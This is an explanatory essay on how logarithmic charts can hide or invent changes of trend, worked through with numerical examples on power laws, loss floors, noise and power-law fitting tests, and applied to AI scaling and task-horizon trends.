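# How logarithmic charts hide or create apparent regime changes in data about AI

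## Logarithmic axes, straight lines and changes of regime

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 8, an example given in the Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Arithmetic vs Logarithmic Line Charts*. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 4 to 8 is four times as long as the step from 1 to 2.

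Many of the best-known charts about artificial intelligence have at least one logarithmic axis. Researchers plot the prediction error of language models against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run), training compute against date, and the length of tasks AI systems can complete against the systems' release dates. The points often fall close to a straight line, and people extend the line to forecast the next few years. How far such a forecast is justified depends on what kind of process produces a straight line on those axes, and on whether a single process produced all the points.

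The base-ten logarithm of a number is the count of factors of ten in it. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 1,000 = 10 × 10 × 10. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and that of 0.01 is −2. Numbers between powers of ten have fractional logarithms, so the logarithm of 2 is about 0.301. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, log(ab) = log a + log b, and powers into multiples, log(a^k) = k log a. Most of what follows depends on those two rules. Zero has no logarithm, so a logarithmic axis cannot include zero, and whoever draws the chart has to choose where the axis starts.

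### The same numbers on four charts

Each of a chart's two axes can be linear or logarithmic. A linear chart has two linear axes. A semi-log plot has a linear horizontal axis, usually time, and a logarithmic vertical one. A log-x chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis and a linear vertical one, and commonly shows benchmark scores against compute. A log-log plot has two logarithmic axes.

The table uses four points that follow the rule y = x²: (1, 1), (10, 100), (100, 10,000) and (1,000, 1,000,000). It gives the slope of the line from each point to the next, measured along the axes of each chart.

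| Stretch | Linear (y against x) | Semi-log (log y against x) | Log-x (y against log x) | Log-log (log y against log x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 1 to 10 | 11 | 0.22 | 99 | 2 |
| x from 10 to 100 | 110 | 0.022 | 9,900 | 2 |
| x from 100 to 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.0022 | 990,000 | 2 |

The line steepens at every point on the linear and log-x charts. On the semi-log plot it flattens, and its last stretch is a hundredth as steep as its first. On the log-log plot it is straight. The same rule holds throughout, but someone looking for a change of pace would find an acceleration on the first two charts, a slowdown on the semi-log plot and no change on the log-log plot.

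### Which process is straight on which chart

In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1925) advised readers who wanted a rough check of a law of growth to transform the variables so that the law would appear as a straight line. For the most common laws, this means using a logarithmic scale on one or both axes.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor b in every unit of time: y = A × b^t. Taking base-10 logarithms gives log y = log A + t log b, which is a straight line on a semi-log plot. The slope, log b, is the number of orders of magnitude the quantity gains per unit of time. The doubling time is 0.301 (log 2) divided by the slope, so it stays the same as the quantity grows. In *Lesson 4*, a training text on graphs from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an imaginary Country B starts with a million people and grows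 by 10% a year. Its slope is log 1.1, or 0.041, so its doubling time is 7.3 years. This matches the lesson's table, where the population passes two million between year 7 and year 8.

Percentages can mislead when growth is fast. Fisher warned that dividing an increase by the starting value overstates the relative growth rate, badly when the increase between two measurements is large. Fisher's measure, the change in the natural logarithm, is better. A quantity that grows 3.3-fold in a year has risen by 230% by simple division and by 119% on Fisher's measure. Stating the doubling time, here seven months, avoids the ambiguity.

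A power law, y = A x^k, becomes log y = log A + k log x, which is a straight line with slope k on a log-log plot. Multiplying x by ten multiplies y by 10^k. If k is 2, y grows a hundredfold; if k is 0.5, it grows a little over threefold; if k is −0.05, it shrinks by about 11%. Unlike exponential growth, a power law has no constant doubling time in x, because each additional unit of x changes y by a smaller percentage than the one before.

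Logarithmic returns follow y = a + b log x and are straight on a log-x chart. The slope b is how much y gains with each tenfold increase in x. If a benchmark score rises by 8 points per order of magnitude of compute, going from 40 to 64 takes a thousand times the compute. This is easy to overlook because each tenfold increase takes up the same length on the axis. A score out of 100 also cannot follow such a line indefinitely.

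Hyperbolic growth follows a rule such as y = C/(T − t), where T is a fixed date at which the quantity would become infinite. The quantity doubles between 80 and 40 years before T and doubles again over the next 20 years, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On a semi-log plot, the curve therefore bends upward throughout and becomes vertical at T, even though the rule never changes. A short piece of the curve can look exponential. Plotting the quantity against the time remaining, T − t, on log-log axes gives a straight line, but this requires already knowing T.

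If training compute multiplies by b every year, and some measure of performance is a power law in compute with exponent k, then performance multiplies by b^k every year. It is exponential in time, and its slope on a semi-log plot is k log b. A straight line on that plot can therefore depend on two others, compute against time on semi-log axes and performance against compute on log-log axes, and it will bend if either of them does.

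### Why people use logarithmic axes

The simplest reason to use a logarithmic axis is that the data span a wide range. According to CDC's table, reported measles cases in the United States fell from 763,000 in 1958 to 44 in 2002, a span of more than four orders of magnitude. Between 1988 and 1990 they rose eightfold, from 3,396 to 27,786. That rise looks like a minor fluctuation on a linear axis tall enough for 1958, where it takes up about 3% of the height, but it takes up more than a fifth of a logarithmic axis that just spans the data.

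The proportional change is also often what the reader wants to know. Willard Brinton's 1914 textbook, excerpted on croton.news, charts the population of the United States and the main European countries from 1800 to 1900. The American curve steepens, but Brinton told readers that this alone did not prove that the percentage growth rate had risen. Steady exponential growth always steepens on a linear axis but forms a straight line on a semi-log plot. The CDC points out that two series growing at the same rate run parallel on a semi-log plot, even if one is a thousand times the size of the other.

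Fisher's reason, that a straight line gives a quick check on a supposed law, is the one that matters most for forecasting. But he cautioned that "diagrams prove nothing" and that they suggest tests and help to explain the results but do not replace the tests.

### A change of regime and a bend on a chart

A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces the data. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, proposed a model in which the average growth rate of a series shifts from time to time between distinct values. The analyst cannot observe these shifts directly and has to infer them from the series.

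In *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, Hamilton (2014) considers whether such shifts are real. He prefers the view that different forces take over in a recession, for instance when falling demand and rising unemployment begin to feed on each other. The sceptical view is that a recession is only a string of unusually bad shocks, and that dividing history into recessions and expansions is an arbitrary way to summarize it. In the simplest version of his model, growth in each quarter is one of two averages plus random noise, with a fixed chance of switching from one average to the other. Hamilton first took the quarters that the official dating committee had labelled as expansions. Growth in them averaged 4.5% a year, and 95% of the time another expansion quarter followed. He then estimated the same quantities from the output figures alone, without the committee's dates, and got very similar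 numbers. This is decent evidence that the labels correspond to something in the data, though a model that assumes two regimes will always produce estimates for two.

A bend is a visible change of slope on a chart, whatever its cause. CDC's text describes a second imaginary country, Country A, which also starts with a million people but gains exactly 100,000 every year. Its line is straight on a linear chart but flattens on a semi-log plot, because 100,000 people are 10% of the population in the first year and only 3.4% in the twentieth. Fisher found the same effect in real data, the weekly weights of a baby. The baby gained close to 1.66 ounces a day throughout, so the weights lie near a straight line, while the logarithm of the weight rises less and less steeply after the first week. That flattening did not reflect a change in how the baby was growing.

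Here the logarithmic chart creates an apparent change, which is one of the two errors such charts can cause. The percentage growth of Country A does fall, and a person who asks only about percentages reads the chart correctly. The mistake is to infer that something happened to the country and then look for the event. Linear axes can cause the same kind of mistake. Flourish's *Linear vs logarithmic*, a guide from a maker of chart software, plots Apple's yearly revenue from 1996 to 2024 on both scales. Revenue takes off dramatically around the launch of the iPhone on the linear chart, while on the logarithmic chart it rises steeply in the early 2000s and grows more slowly in the last ten years.

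The opposite error is to miss a real change because the chart hides it. Early in the Covid pandemic, a popular web page called Covid Trends plotted each country's new cases in the past week against its total cases, with both axes logarithmic. While cases grow exponentially, the past week's cases are a constant share of the total, so the country's line has a slope of 1 whatever the growth rate, and the rate affects only how high the line sits. The past week accounts for 80% of the total if cases double every three days, and 55% if they double every six. Those two lines are only 0.16 of an order of magnitude apart, on axes that span several orders of magnitude. Yet after thirty days, the faster epidemic has grown about a thousandfold and the slower one 32-fold. A country that went from the faster rate to the slower would have gone through a very important regime change, but its line would barely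 have dipped.

The blog post *When logarithmic scales hide information* (2020) criticized this and suspected that the chart was partly meant to play down the differences. The design does make it easy to spot a country that has left exponential growth altogether, though, and visitors could switch to linear scales. Fisher had noticed that a simpler way to hide a change is to draw the line nearly vertical or horizontal, because the eye judges such slopes poorly. Compression at the top of the axis and constants added to the data can also hide a change or create a false one.

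Whether there has been a regime change also depends on which process is meant. Suppose that performance follows a fixed power law in training compute, and that AI companies slow their spending on compute. Performance plotted against time will bend because of the regime change in investment, even though the relation between compute and performance is the same as before. A reader cannot tell from the chart against time which of the two changed.

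### The three AI series

Researchers usually plot loss against scale on log-log axes. Loss is a language model's average error in predicting text, and scale means the number of adjustable values in the model, the amount of training data or the training compute. Developers fit a line to the points and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger training run before they pay for it.

Semi-log plots can show growth over time, such as growth in the training compute of leading AI models or in world economic output over centuries. Forecasters extend the line to estimate how large future training runs will be, or whether economic growth will stay exponential or speed up.

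Benchmark trends relate what AI systems can do to when they were released. The most discussed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system's predicted chance of success is 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). This length is the system's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* uses trends of this kind to forecast that AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, if the trends hold.

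Growth in AI time horizons may have sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period and at 130.8 days from 2023 on. Over two years the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 13 and the faster by 48, so a bend that looks modest on a semi-log plot greatly changes the forecast. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the faster trend is easier to see on a logarithmic scale. This is an advantage of such scales, because on a linear one any exponential seems to take off at the end. The evidence for a change was thin at first. METR's original suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points, according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

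What the vertical axis measures also matters. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. METR's hours are at least a physical unit, but METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The same month, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported METR's estimate for the scores of Anthropic's models and METR's caution that the cause was uncertain. If Lewis is right, the figure of 1.9 depends partly on how the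 benchmark's points are spaced.

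## How log axes hide and create bends

A logarithmic axis hides a change mainly by compressing it. On a vertical axis 16 cm tall that covers eight orders of magnitude, each order gets 2 cm. A value at half the trend appears 0.6 cm below it, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30. A value 20% below the trend appears 0.2 cm below it, about the height of a plotted dot. On a linear axis of the same height that starts at zero, with the trend value at the top, the gaps would be 8 cm and 3.2 cm.

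A logarithmic horizontal axis also compresses large values. On an axis from 1 to a million, the last doubling, from 500,000 to a million, covers half of the linear range but takes up only 5% of the width. If the axis shows training compute, every run more than half the size of the largest has to fit into that 5%. On a chart 16 cm wide, a change that began at 500,000 would occupy less than a centimetre.

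### A change that a single line absorbs

Suppose y falls as x^(−0.30) from x = 1 to x = 100,000, and as x^(−0.20) from there to x = 1,000,000. This is a real regime change. Each tenfold increase in x cuts y by half in the first range and by 37% in the second.

At x = 1,000,000, the new rule has applied for one order of magnitude, and y is 10^0.1 = 1.26 times what the old rule gives. On the axis described above, that gap is 2 mm. A least-squares line through 61 points, evenly spaced at ten steps per order of magnitude, has a slope of −0.292 and an R-squared of 0.999. R-squared is the share of the vertical variance that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. If the exponent had changed at 500,000 instead, the gap at a million would be only 7%.

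The gap matters when someone extends the line. At x = 10^9, three orders of magnitude past the data, y is 2.5 times what the old rule predicts. The line fitted to all 61 points does slightly better because the last ten points pull it up, but its forecast is still too low by a factor of 2.2.

R-squared is so high here because it compares the misfit with the total vertical spread of the points. Log y falls by 1.7 over the range, so a misfit of a few hundredths barely lowers R-squared. For the same reason, many curves that keep falling across several orders of magnitude will have a high R-squared even if they aren't straight.

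Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, and Shalizi (2004) pointed out in *Speaking Truth to Power About Weblogs* that on log-log axes this range can be several orders of magnitude long. Shalizi drew ten thousand random numbers from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the numbers follow a bell curve, and kept the 5,112 that were at least 1. A straight line fitted to their distribution on log-log axes had an R-squared of 0.962 over four orders of magnitude. With exact probabilities in place of the random sample, R-squared rose to 0.994. But a log-normal distribution is not a power law, which would be a straight line on these axes. The curve that gives the share of log-normal numbers above each size becomes four times as steep, going from a slope of −0.27 at 1 to −1.1 at 10,000.

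A low R-squared is still evidence against a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, explain that a large sample from a true power law rarely produces a low value. A high value is only weak evidence for one, because many other distributions also produce high values. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, likewise warns that an R-squared near 1 is not evidence that the model would be likely to produce the data.

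### A bend that comes from a constant

Now take a process that never changes:

L = 1.7 + 10 x^(−0.3)

If a model's loss L is the sum of an irreducible loss of 1.7 and a term that follows an exact power law, then L itself is not a power law, so its line on a log-log plot bends.

The size of the bend follows from the local slope, the slope of the curve at a single point on log-log axes. In calculus terms this is d(log L)/d(log x), which equals (x/L) × dL/dx. Differentiating L gives dL/dx = −0.3 × 10 x^(−1.3). Multiplying by x/L gives −0.3 × 10 x^(−0.3)/L, and since 10 x^(−0.3) is L − 1.7,

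local slope = −0.3 (L − 1.7)/L

The fraction (L − 1.7)/L is the share of the loss above the floor. It falls from 85% at x = 1 to 27% at x = 10,000, so the steepness of the line shrinks from 0.26 to 0.08. To a reader who expects a straight line, returns to scale will appear to collapse, even though the exponent is 0.3 throughout.

A straight line fitted to the values of L at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 has a slope of −0.18 and an R-squared of 0.976. At a million, the line gives a loss of 0.93, but the true value is 1.86, and L cannot fall below 1.7.

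The sign of the exponent determines which end of the line bends. *Power Laws, Log-Log Plots, and Those Pesky Additive Constants*, a 2015 blog post, uses the growing example y = 0.01 + x². The constant dominates at small x, where the line is nearly flat, and the slope approaches 2 only once x is well above 0.1. Someone with data from only the flat part might reject a correct theory. In a falling power law, such as the one for loss, the constant dominates at large x, which is the end forecasters extend.

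### Subtracting the wrong floor

Plotting L minus the floor, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) does, seems to solve the problem, but it requires knowing the floor. Subtracting an estimate F gives L − F = (1.7 − F) + 10 x^(−0.3), so any error in F remains as a new constant. The table gives the local slope for the correct floor and for floors 0.1 too low and 0.1 too high.

| x | L | Slope of L | Slope of L − 1.6 | Slope of L − 1.7 | Slope of L − 1.8 |
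|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.70 | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 4.21 | −0.18 | −0.29 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 10,000 | 2.33 | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.86 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.81 |

Progress appears to slow down with an assumed floor of 1.6 and to speed up with one of 1.8. With 1.8, the logarithm becomes undefined at x = 4.6 million, where L reaches the assumed floor. An error of 0.1 in the floor is less than 1% of the loss at the left of the chart but 63% of what remains above the true floor at x = 1 million, so the bend grows toward the end of the data.

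Real training runs have the same problem. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent of one family of language models by nearly a factor of two. They warn that subtracting a floor requires an extremely accurate estimate of it.

The choice of floor is especially important when the reported finding is itself a bend. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained language models on simulated faulty hardware and found that the loss above the floor falls faster at large sizes than it would under a power law. They could not determine the floor from their runs, so they fixed it at about 1.5. A floor set too high would create this kind of bend by itself. They report that the choice made no qualitative difference. If hardware faults raise the true floor, as seems plausible,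 then 1.5 is more likely to be too low, which would make the bend look smaller than it is.

### Shifted origins and sums of power laws

Adding a constant to x also bends a straight line on log-log axes. Suppose y = t², where t is the time since a process began, but someone starts counting ten units late. Their x is t − 10, so y = (x + 10)², and the local slope is 2x/(x + 10). This slope is 0.18 at x = 1, 1 at x = 10 and 1.98 at x = 1,000. The flat start and later take-off on the chart both come from the choice of starting date.

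Starting ten units early has the opposite effect, making growth appear to slow. The local slope is then 2x/(x − 10), which falls from 4 at x = 20 to 2.2 at x = 110. A linear time axis avoids this problem, since moving the starting date of an exponential on a semi-log plot only shifts the line sideways. The problem arises when time is on a logarithmic axis, as in charts of history that measure time backwards from the present.

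Adding two power laws also bends the line. The local slope of the sum is the average of the two slopes, weighted by each term's share of the total. For y = 10 x^(−0.5) + x^(−0.1), the steep term makes up ten elevenths of the total at x = 1, and the slope is −0.46. The terms are equal at x = 316, where the slope is −0.30. By x = 100,000 the shallow term dominates and the slope is −0.14. Both exponents stay fixed throughout, even though the curve looks like a process that has stalled. A floor is the special case in which the second exponent is zero.

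Over a short range, the sum looks like a single power law. Between x = 100 and x = 1,000, a plain power law with an exponent of −0.30 stays within 1.4% of it. At x = 1,000,000, this power law gives 0.10, while the sum is 0.26. Fitting a sum instead is also difficult. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that terms with similar exponents are almost impossible to separate over a narrow range of scales, and that small amounts of noise in the data then cause severe errors in extrapolation.

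### Noise that is even on only one scale

Noise that is symmetric on a linear scale can bend a trend on a logarithmic axis. Suppose the true values fall from 1,000 to 100, 10 and 1, and each measurement is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. At 1,000 the errors are too small to see. At 10 the readings are 15 and 5, and on a logarithmic axis the low reading is much further from the true value (0.30 of an order of magnitude) than the high one (0.18). Their midpoint on the axis is 8.7, so the trend dips 13% below the true value. At 1 the readings are 6 and −4. A logarithmic axis cannot show −4, and if the analyst drops it, only the 6 remains. That is six times the true value, so the trend bends sharply up.

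Other noise is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. If readings are equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two, a true value of 100 produces readings of 200 and 50. Both are equally far from 100 on a logarithmic axis, but their average is 125, so averaging the raw numbers puts the trend 25% too high. As long as the noise stays the same size in percentage terms, this raises the whole line without bending it. If the noise shrinks over time, for instance because later measurements use more data, the excess shrinks too and the slope changes.

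The kind of noise also affects the margin of error for a fitted slope, because the usual formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Shalizi observed that when the frequencies in a large sample follow a bell curve around the true probabilities, their logarithms cannot. He advised readers to discard papers that report margins from this formula for a line fitted to a distribution on log-log axes.

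### Residuals and local slopes

A residual plot removes the fitted line and enlarges the deviations from it. In the example where the exponent changes at 100,000, the points lie 3% above the single fitted line at x = 1, 6% below it at 100,000 and 17% above it at a million. On a 16 cm vertical axis that spans a tenth of an order of magnitude, these deviations look 80 times as tall as on the original chart, and the points form a lopsided U with a sharp corner instead of an apparently straight line.

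The curve with a floor of 1.7 also leaves U-shaped residuals. The points are 11% above the fitted line at x = 1, 10% below it at 100 and 12% above it at 10,000. Residuals are therefore good for detecting that the data do not follow a straight line, but much less useful for explaining why. Zhilin Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists a missed regime change, a change in the mix of training data and a fault in the training method among the possible reasons for this pattern.

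Plotting the local slope against x helps narrow down the kind of bend, because a straight line has a constant slope and each kind of bend changes the slope differently.

| Cause | Residuals from a single line | Local slope, from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| A falling power law becomes shallower at one point | U with a corner | Steps from one level to another |
| Floor left in, or set too low | Smooth U | Slides towards zero |
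| Floor set too high | Upside-down U | Grows ever steeper |
| Counting starts too late, in a growing power law | Smooth U | Too low at first, then settles |
| Sum of two falling power laws | Smooth U | Slides from one exponent to the other |
| Noise that is even on the linear scale | Scatter widens at low values, mostly downward | Erratic at low values |

The slope plot is hard to read with real data because it exaggerates noise. With ten points per order of magnitude and errors of about 5%, the slope between two neighbouring points is uncertain by about 0.30, which is as large as the exponent in the examples. Fitting a line to the eleven points that span a whole order of magnitude reduces the uncertainty to 0.02, but it also blurs any change within that window. In the example with a change at 100,000, a window centred on the change gives a slope of −0.25, which doesn't match the slope on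 either side. Only the last window gives −0.20.

Maraun, Rust and Timmer (2004), in *Tempting long-memory*, encountered this trade-off in climate research. Several teams had reported that temperature records have a long memory, meaning that the influence of past temperatures fades as a power law rather than exponentially. Their evidence was a straight line on a log-log plot of the size of fluctuations against the time over which they build up. Maraun and colleagues simulated a true long-memory process and a combination of three short-memory processes, with time scales of 3 days, 21 days and about a year and a half. They then estimated the slope in sliding windows of 5, 21 and 53 points. The slopes were too noisy to interpret in small windows and biased in large ones. Fitting one line to all the points is the extreme case of a large window, and it cannot show whether the slope is constant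 because it yields only one slope.

They also ran each simulation a thousand times to measure how much the slope varies by chance. At short time scales, the two processes differed clearly: the short-memory slope fell steadily, while the long-memory slope stayed level. Beyond roughly 300 days, the two slopes were about the same, even though each record held more than 70,000 daily values. The slope plot therefore did not distinguish a power law from the short-memory process at long time scales, where a power law would matter most.

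Fluid dynamics has a similar check. Near a wall, the average speed of a turbulent flow should rise with the logarithm of the distance from the wall, which gives a straight line on a log-x chart. *On the streamwise velocity variance in the near-wall region of turbulent flows*, a 2024 study of computer simulations, found that the speeds cluster around a common line of this kind. A logarithmic layer would also produce a level stretch on the slope plot, but the plot showed two peaks. The slopes scattered widely for one of the simulations, and they would need much longer simulations to settle than the speeds do.

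Even a clean plot may not show whether a change is real or only apparent. On log-log axes, two straight pieces that meet at x = 100, with slopes of −0.22 and −0.13, stay within 3% of the curve L = 1.7 + 10 x^(−0.3) from x = 1 to 10,000. With errors of 5% and a handful of points, an analyst could reasonably report a break at 100, although the curve has none. The two fits diverge beyond the data, and at x = 1,000,000 the broken line gives 1.25 and the curve 1.86. Either process could have produced the points, so determining which one did in a particular dataset takes more data, a longer range or independent knowledge of the floor (1.7 in this curve).

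## Statistical tests for power-law distributions

The most complete statistical tests of straight lines on log-log plots are for charts that show how common different sizes are, such as how many cities have a given population or how many earthquakes have a given strength. Researchers used to plot a histogram of the sizes on log-log axes and announce a power law if it looked straight. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* proposed a stricter procedure, which is now standard.

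In a power-law distribution, the probability density of a size x is proportional to x^(−α) for sizes above a lower cut-off, x_min. The exponent α usually lies between 2 and 3. The share of observations at least as large as x is then (x/x_min)^(−(α − 1)), which is a straight line with slope −(α − 1) on a log-log plot. If α is 2.5, each tenfold increase in size cuts that share by a factor of about 32.

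### The procedure, applied to ten towns

An analyst fitting a power law to town populations first has to decide which small towns to leave out, because real power laws mostly hold only for the larger values. A cut-off that is too low includes data that follow some other rule and biases the estimated exponent, while one that is too high discards usable data.

The analyst tries each observed value as the cut-off and fits an exponent to the towns at or above it by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n observations, the logarithm of the likelihood is

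n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

with a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n. With a cut-off of 10, seven towns remain. The natural logarithms of their ratios to 10 add up to 6.47, so α is 1 + 7/6.47 = 2.08, with a standard error of 0.41.

The analyst chooses the cut-off with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the share of the data at or above any given size and the share the fitted power law predicts. With a cut-off of 2,000 people, the fitted exponent is 1.51 and the power law predicts that 44% of the towns have 10,000 people or more. The actual share is 70%, so the distance is 0.26. It falls to 0.24 with a cut-off of 4,000, 0.21 with 6,000 and 0.14 with 10,000, then rises again because so few towns are left. The best cut-off is therefore 10,000, which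 gives an exponent of 2.08 instead of 1.51.

Even a sample from a true power law deviates a little from the fitted curve, so the next step is to estimate how large a deviation chance would produce. The analyst simulates many datasets of ten towns. Each simulated town has a 7 in 10 chance of being drawn from the fitted power law and a 3 in 10 chance of being a copy of one of the three small towns. The analyst fits every simulated dataset from scratch, including the cut-off, because the cut-off for the real data was also chosen to give the best fit. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose distance from their own fitted curve is larger than that of the real data. About 2,500 simulations are enough to estimate the p-value to within 0.01, and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less. The ten towns would pass easily, since their distance of one seventh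 is the smallest possible with seven observations.

Passing the test means little when the sample is small. In their simulations, samples of up to 100 values from a log-normal or an exponential distribution typically passed as power laws too. The last step is therefore to fit rival distributions to the same data and compare their likelihoods. For the seven towns, the likelihood of the power law is 2.6 times that of an exponential distribution. The economist Quang Vuong devised a test that compares the logarithm of this ratio with how much it varies from one observation to the next. Here the p-value is 0.55, which is too high to favour either distribution. If both fit equally well, chance would produce a ratio at least this lopsided more than half the time.

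### Why a line through the histogram gives the wrong exponent

The older method was to fit a least-squares line to the log-log histogram and read off its slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tried several versions of this method on 10,000 random numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5.

| Method | Estimate, whole numbers | Estimate, continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram with bins of equal width | 1.5 | 1.39 |
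| Line through a histogram with bins that widen with size | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| Line through the share above each size, equal bins | 2.37 | 2.48 |
| Line through the share above each size, no bins | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.49 | 2.50 |

These errors are large enough to ruin a forecast. Someone who used the estimate of 1.39 would expect 41% of observations to be more than ten times the minimum, but the true figure is 3%. The usual error formula also greatly understates the error. It gives a margin of 0.02 for the estimate of 1.19, but that estimate is too low by 1.31.

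*Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (Virkar and Clauset, 2012) traces much of the bias to the right-hand end of the histogram, where many bins contain one observation or none. A logarithmic fit leaves out the empty bins, so the remaining bins keep the fitted line too high. A larger sample moves the problem further right but doesn't remove it. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows a histogram of a million random numbers from a power law, and its tail is still noisy.

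Maximum likelihood can also give a wrong estimate if the analyst uses the wrong formula. The formula above is for continuous values, and it gave 4.46 when applied to the whole numbers. The formula for whole numbers gave the 2.49 in the table.

Sometimes the analyst has only the histogram, because the original measurements are lost or were only ever accurate to an order of magnitude. Virkar and Clauset adapted the whole procedure to such data by working with the probability that an observation falls in each bin. If the edge of each bin is c times the previous one, the estimate simplifies to

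α = 1 + log_c(1 + 1/m)

where m is how many bins above the lowest one the observations lie, on average. Sorting the seven larger towns into bins of 10–20, 20–40, 40–80 and 80–160 gives counts of 3, 2, 1 and 1. The average m is 1, so α = 1 + log₂ 2 = 2, close to the 2.08 from the exact populations. Binning does more damage to the comparison between distributions. In their simulations, it took about 300 observations to reject a power law when the data were really log-normal, and more than that when the bins were coarser.

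### The log-normal as a rival

The log-normal distribution is the hardest rival to rule out, and its formula shows why. If σ is the standard deviation of ln x and μ is its mean, the density is proportional to

(1/x) exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²))

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to ln x gives the local slope on a log-log plot:

local slope = −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

Each time x grows tenfold, ln x rises by 2.3, so the slope changes by 2.3/σ². That change is 2.3 when σ = 1, which is easy to notice, but only 0.14 when σ = 4.

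Such a wide log-normal is nearly straight on log-log axes over any range that data are likely to cover. Between the median and a thousand times the median, its slope changes only from −1 to −1.43. The density falls by a factor of more than four thousand over that range, but a straight line can stay within about 20% of it. Three orders of magnitude beyond that range, the same line overestimates the density by a factor of 24. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman warn of similar errors in forecasts of major earthquakes and meteor impacts.

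### Verdicts on 24 datasets

They then applied the procedure to 24 real datasets that had each been said to follow a power law. The fit test rejected the power law for seven of them. After also comparing the power law with rival distributions, they sorted the datasets into four groups. A power law "with cut-off" is one multiplied by an exponential decay, which makes the very largest values much rarer than a pure power law implies.

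| Support for a power law | Number | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate: fits, but so do rivals | 10 | Bird sightings, blackouts, book sales, cities, religions, wars, citations, papers per mathematician, protein interactions, terrorist attacks |
| Only with a cut-off | 10 | Wildfires, solar flares, earthquakes, surnames, website hits, web links, Internet connections, phone calls, email address books, species per genus |
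| None | 3 | Web download sizes, wealth of the richest Americans, a metabolic network |

The likelihood ratio for the word frequencies, the one case labelled "good", leans towards the power law over the log-normal, but with a p-value of 0.69 the comparison is inconclusive. The fit test is not enough on its own. Solar flares passed it with a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, yet adding a cut-off improved the fit decisively.

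Sample size also explains much of the pattern. All nine datasets with fewer than 300 observations above the lower cut-off passed the fit test, compared with eight of the other 15. The wars, with 70 observations above the cut-off, and the religions, with 39, may have passed mainly because there was too little data to reject a power law.

### Are networks scale-free?

These tests are most hotly disputed in the study of networks. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a network is scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported this pattern in three networks and proposed that it was universal. Holme (2019) recalls in *Rare and everywhere* that many papers soon claimed to have found other scale-free networks, typically because a log-log plot looked straight enough.

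Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, ran the tests on 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and other fields. Many of these had directed links or several kinds of link, so they converted each network into one or more simple networks and tested those. Only 4% met the strictest standard, which required a plausible power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 in nearly all of the simple versions, and no alternative distribution that fit better. In 29%, a power law was at least plausible for half of the versions. They found no evidence of any kind for a power law in 49%. The log-normal fit better than the power law in 48% of the networks and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive in the rest.

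Fungal and slime-mould networks, which nobody would have expected to be scale-free, made up 28% of the collection. Leaving them out raised the share of networks with a plausible power law from 29% to 40%, but the share meeting the strictest standard rose only to 5%. The conclusion that strongly scale-free networks are rare therefore doesn't depend on including the fungal and slime-mould networks.

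In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) responded to an earlier version of the study by arguing that a pure power law is an unrealistic standard. Even preferential attachment, the best-known model of how scale-free networks grow, does not produce one exactly. They allow the power law to be multiplied by any slowly varying function, such as log k. The value of such a function at 2k, divided by its value at k, approaches 1 as k grows. By this definition, 49% of the undirected networks in their own collection had power-law degree distributions.

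Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no hypothesis test is possible under the looser definition. A distribution can have any shape up to some very large size and still qualify, so no finite sample can prove that it doesn't. They instead checked whether three estimators agreed that the exponent was below 5, a threshold they call completely arbitrary.

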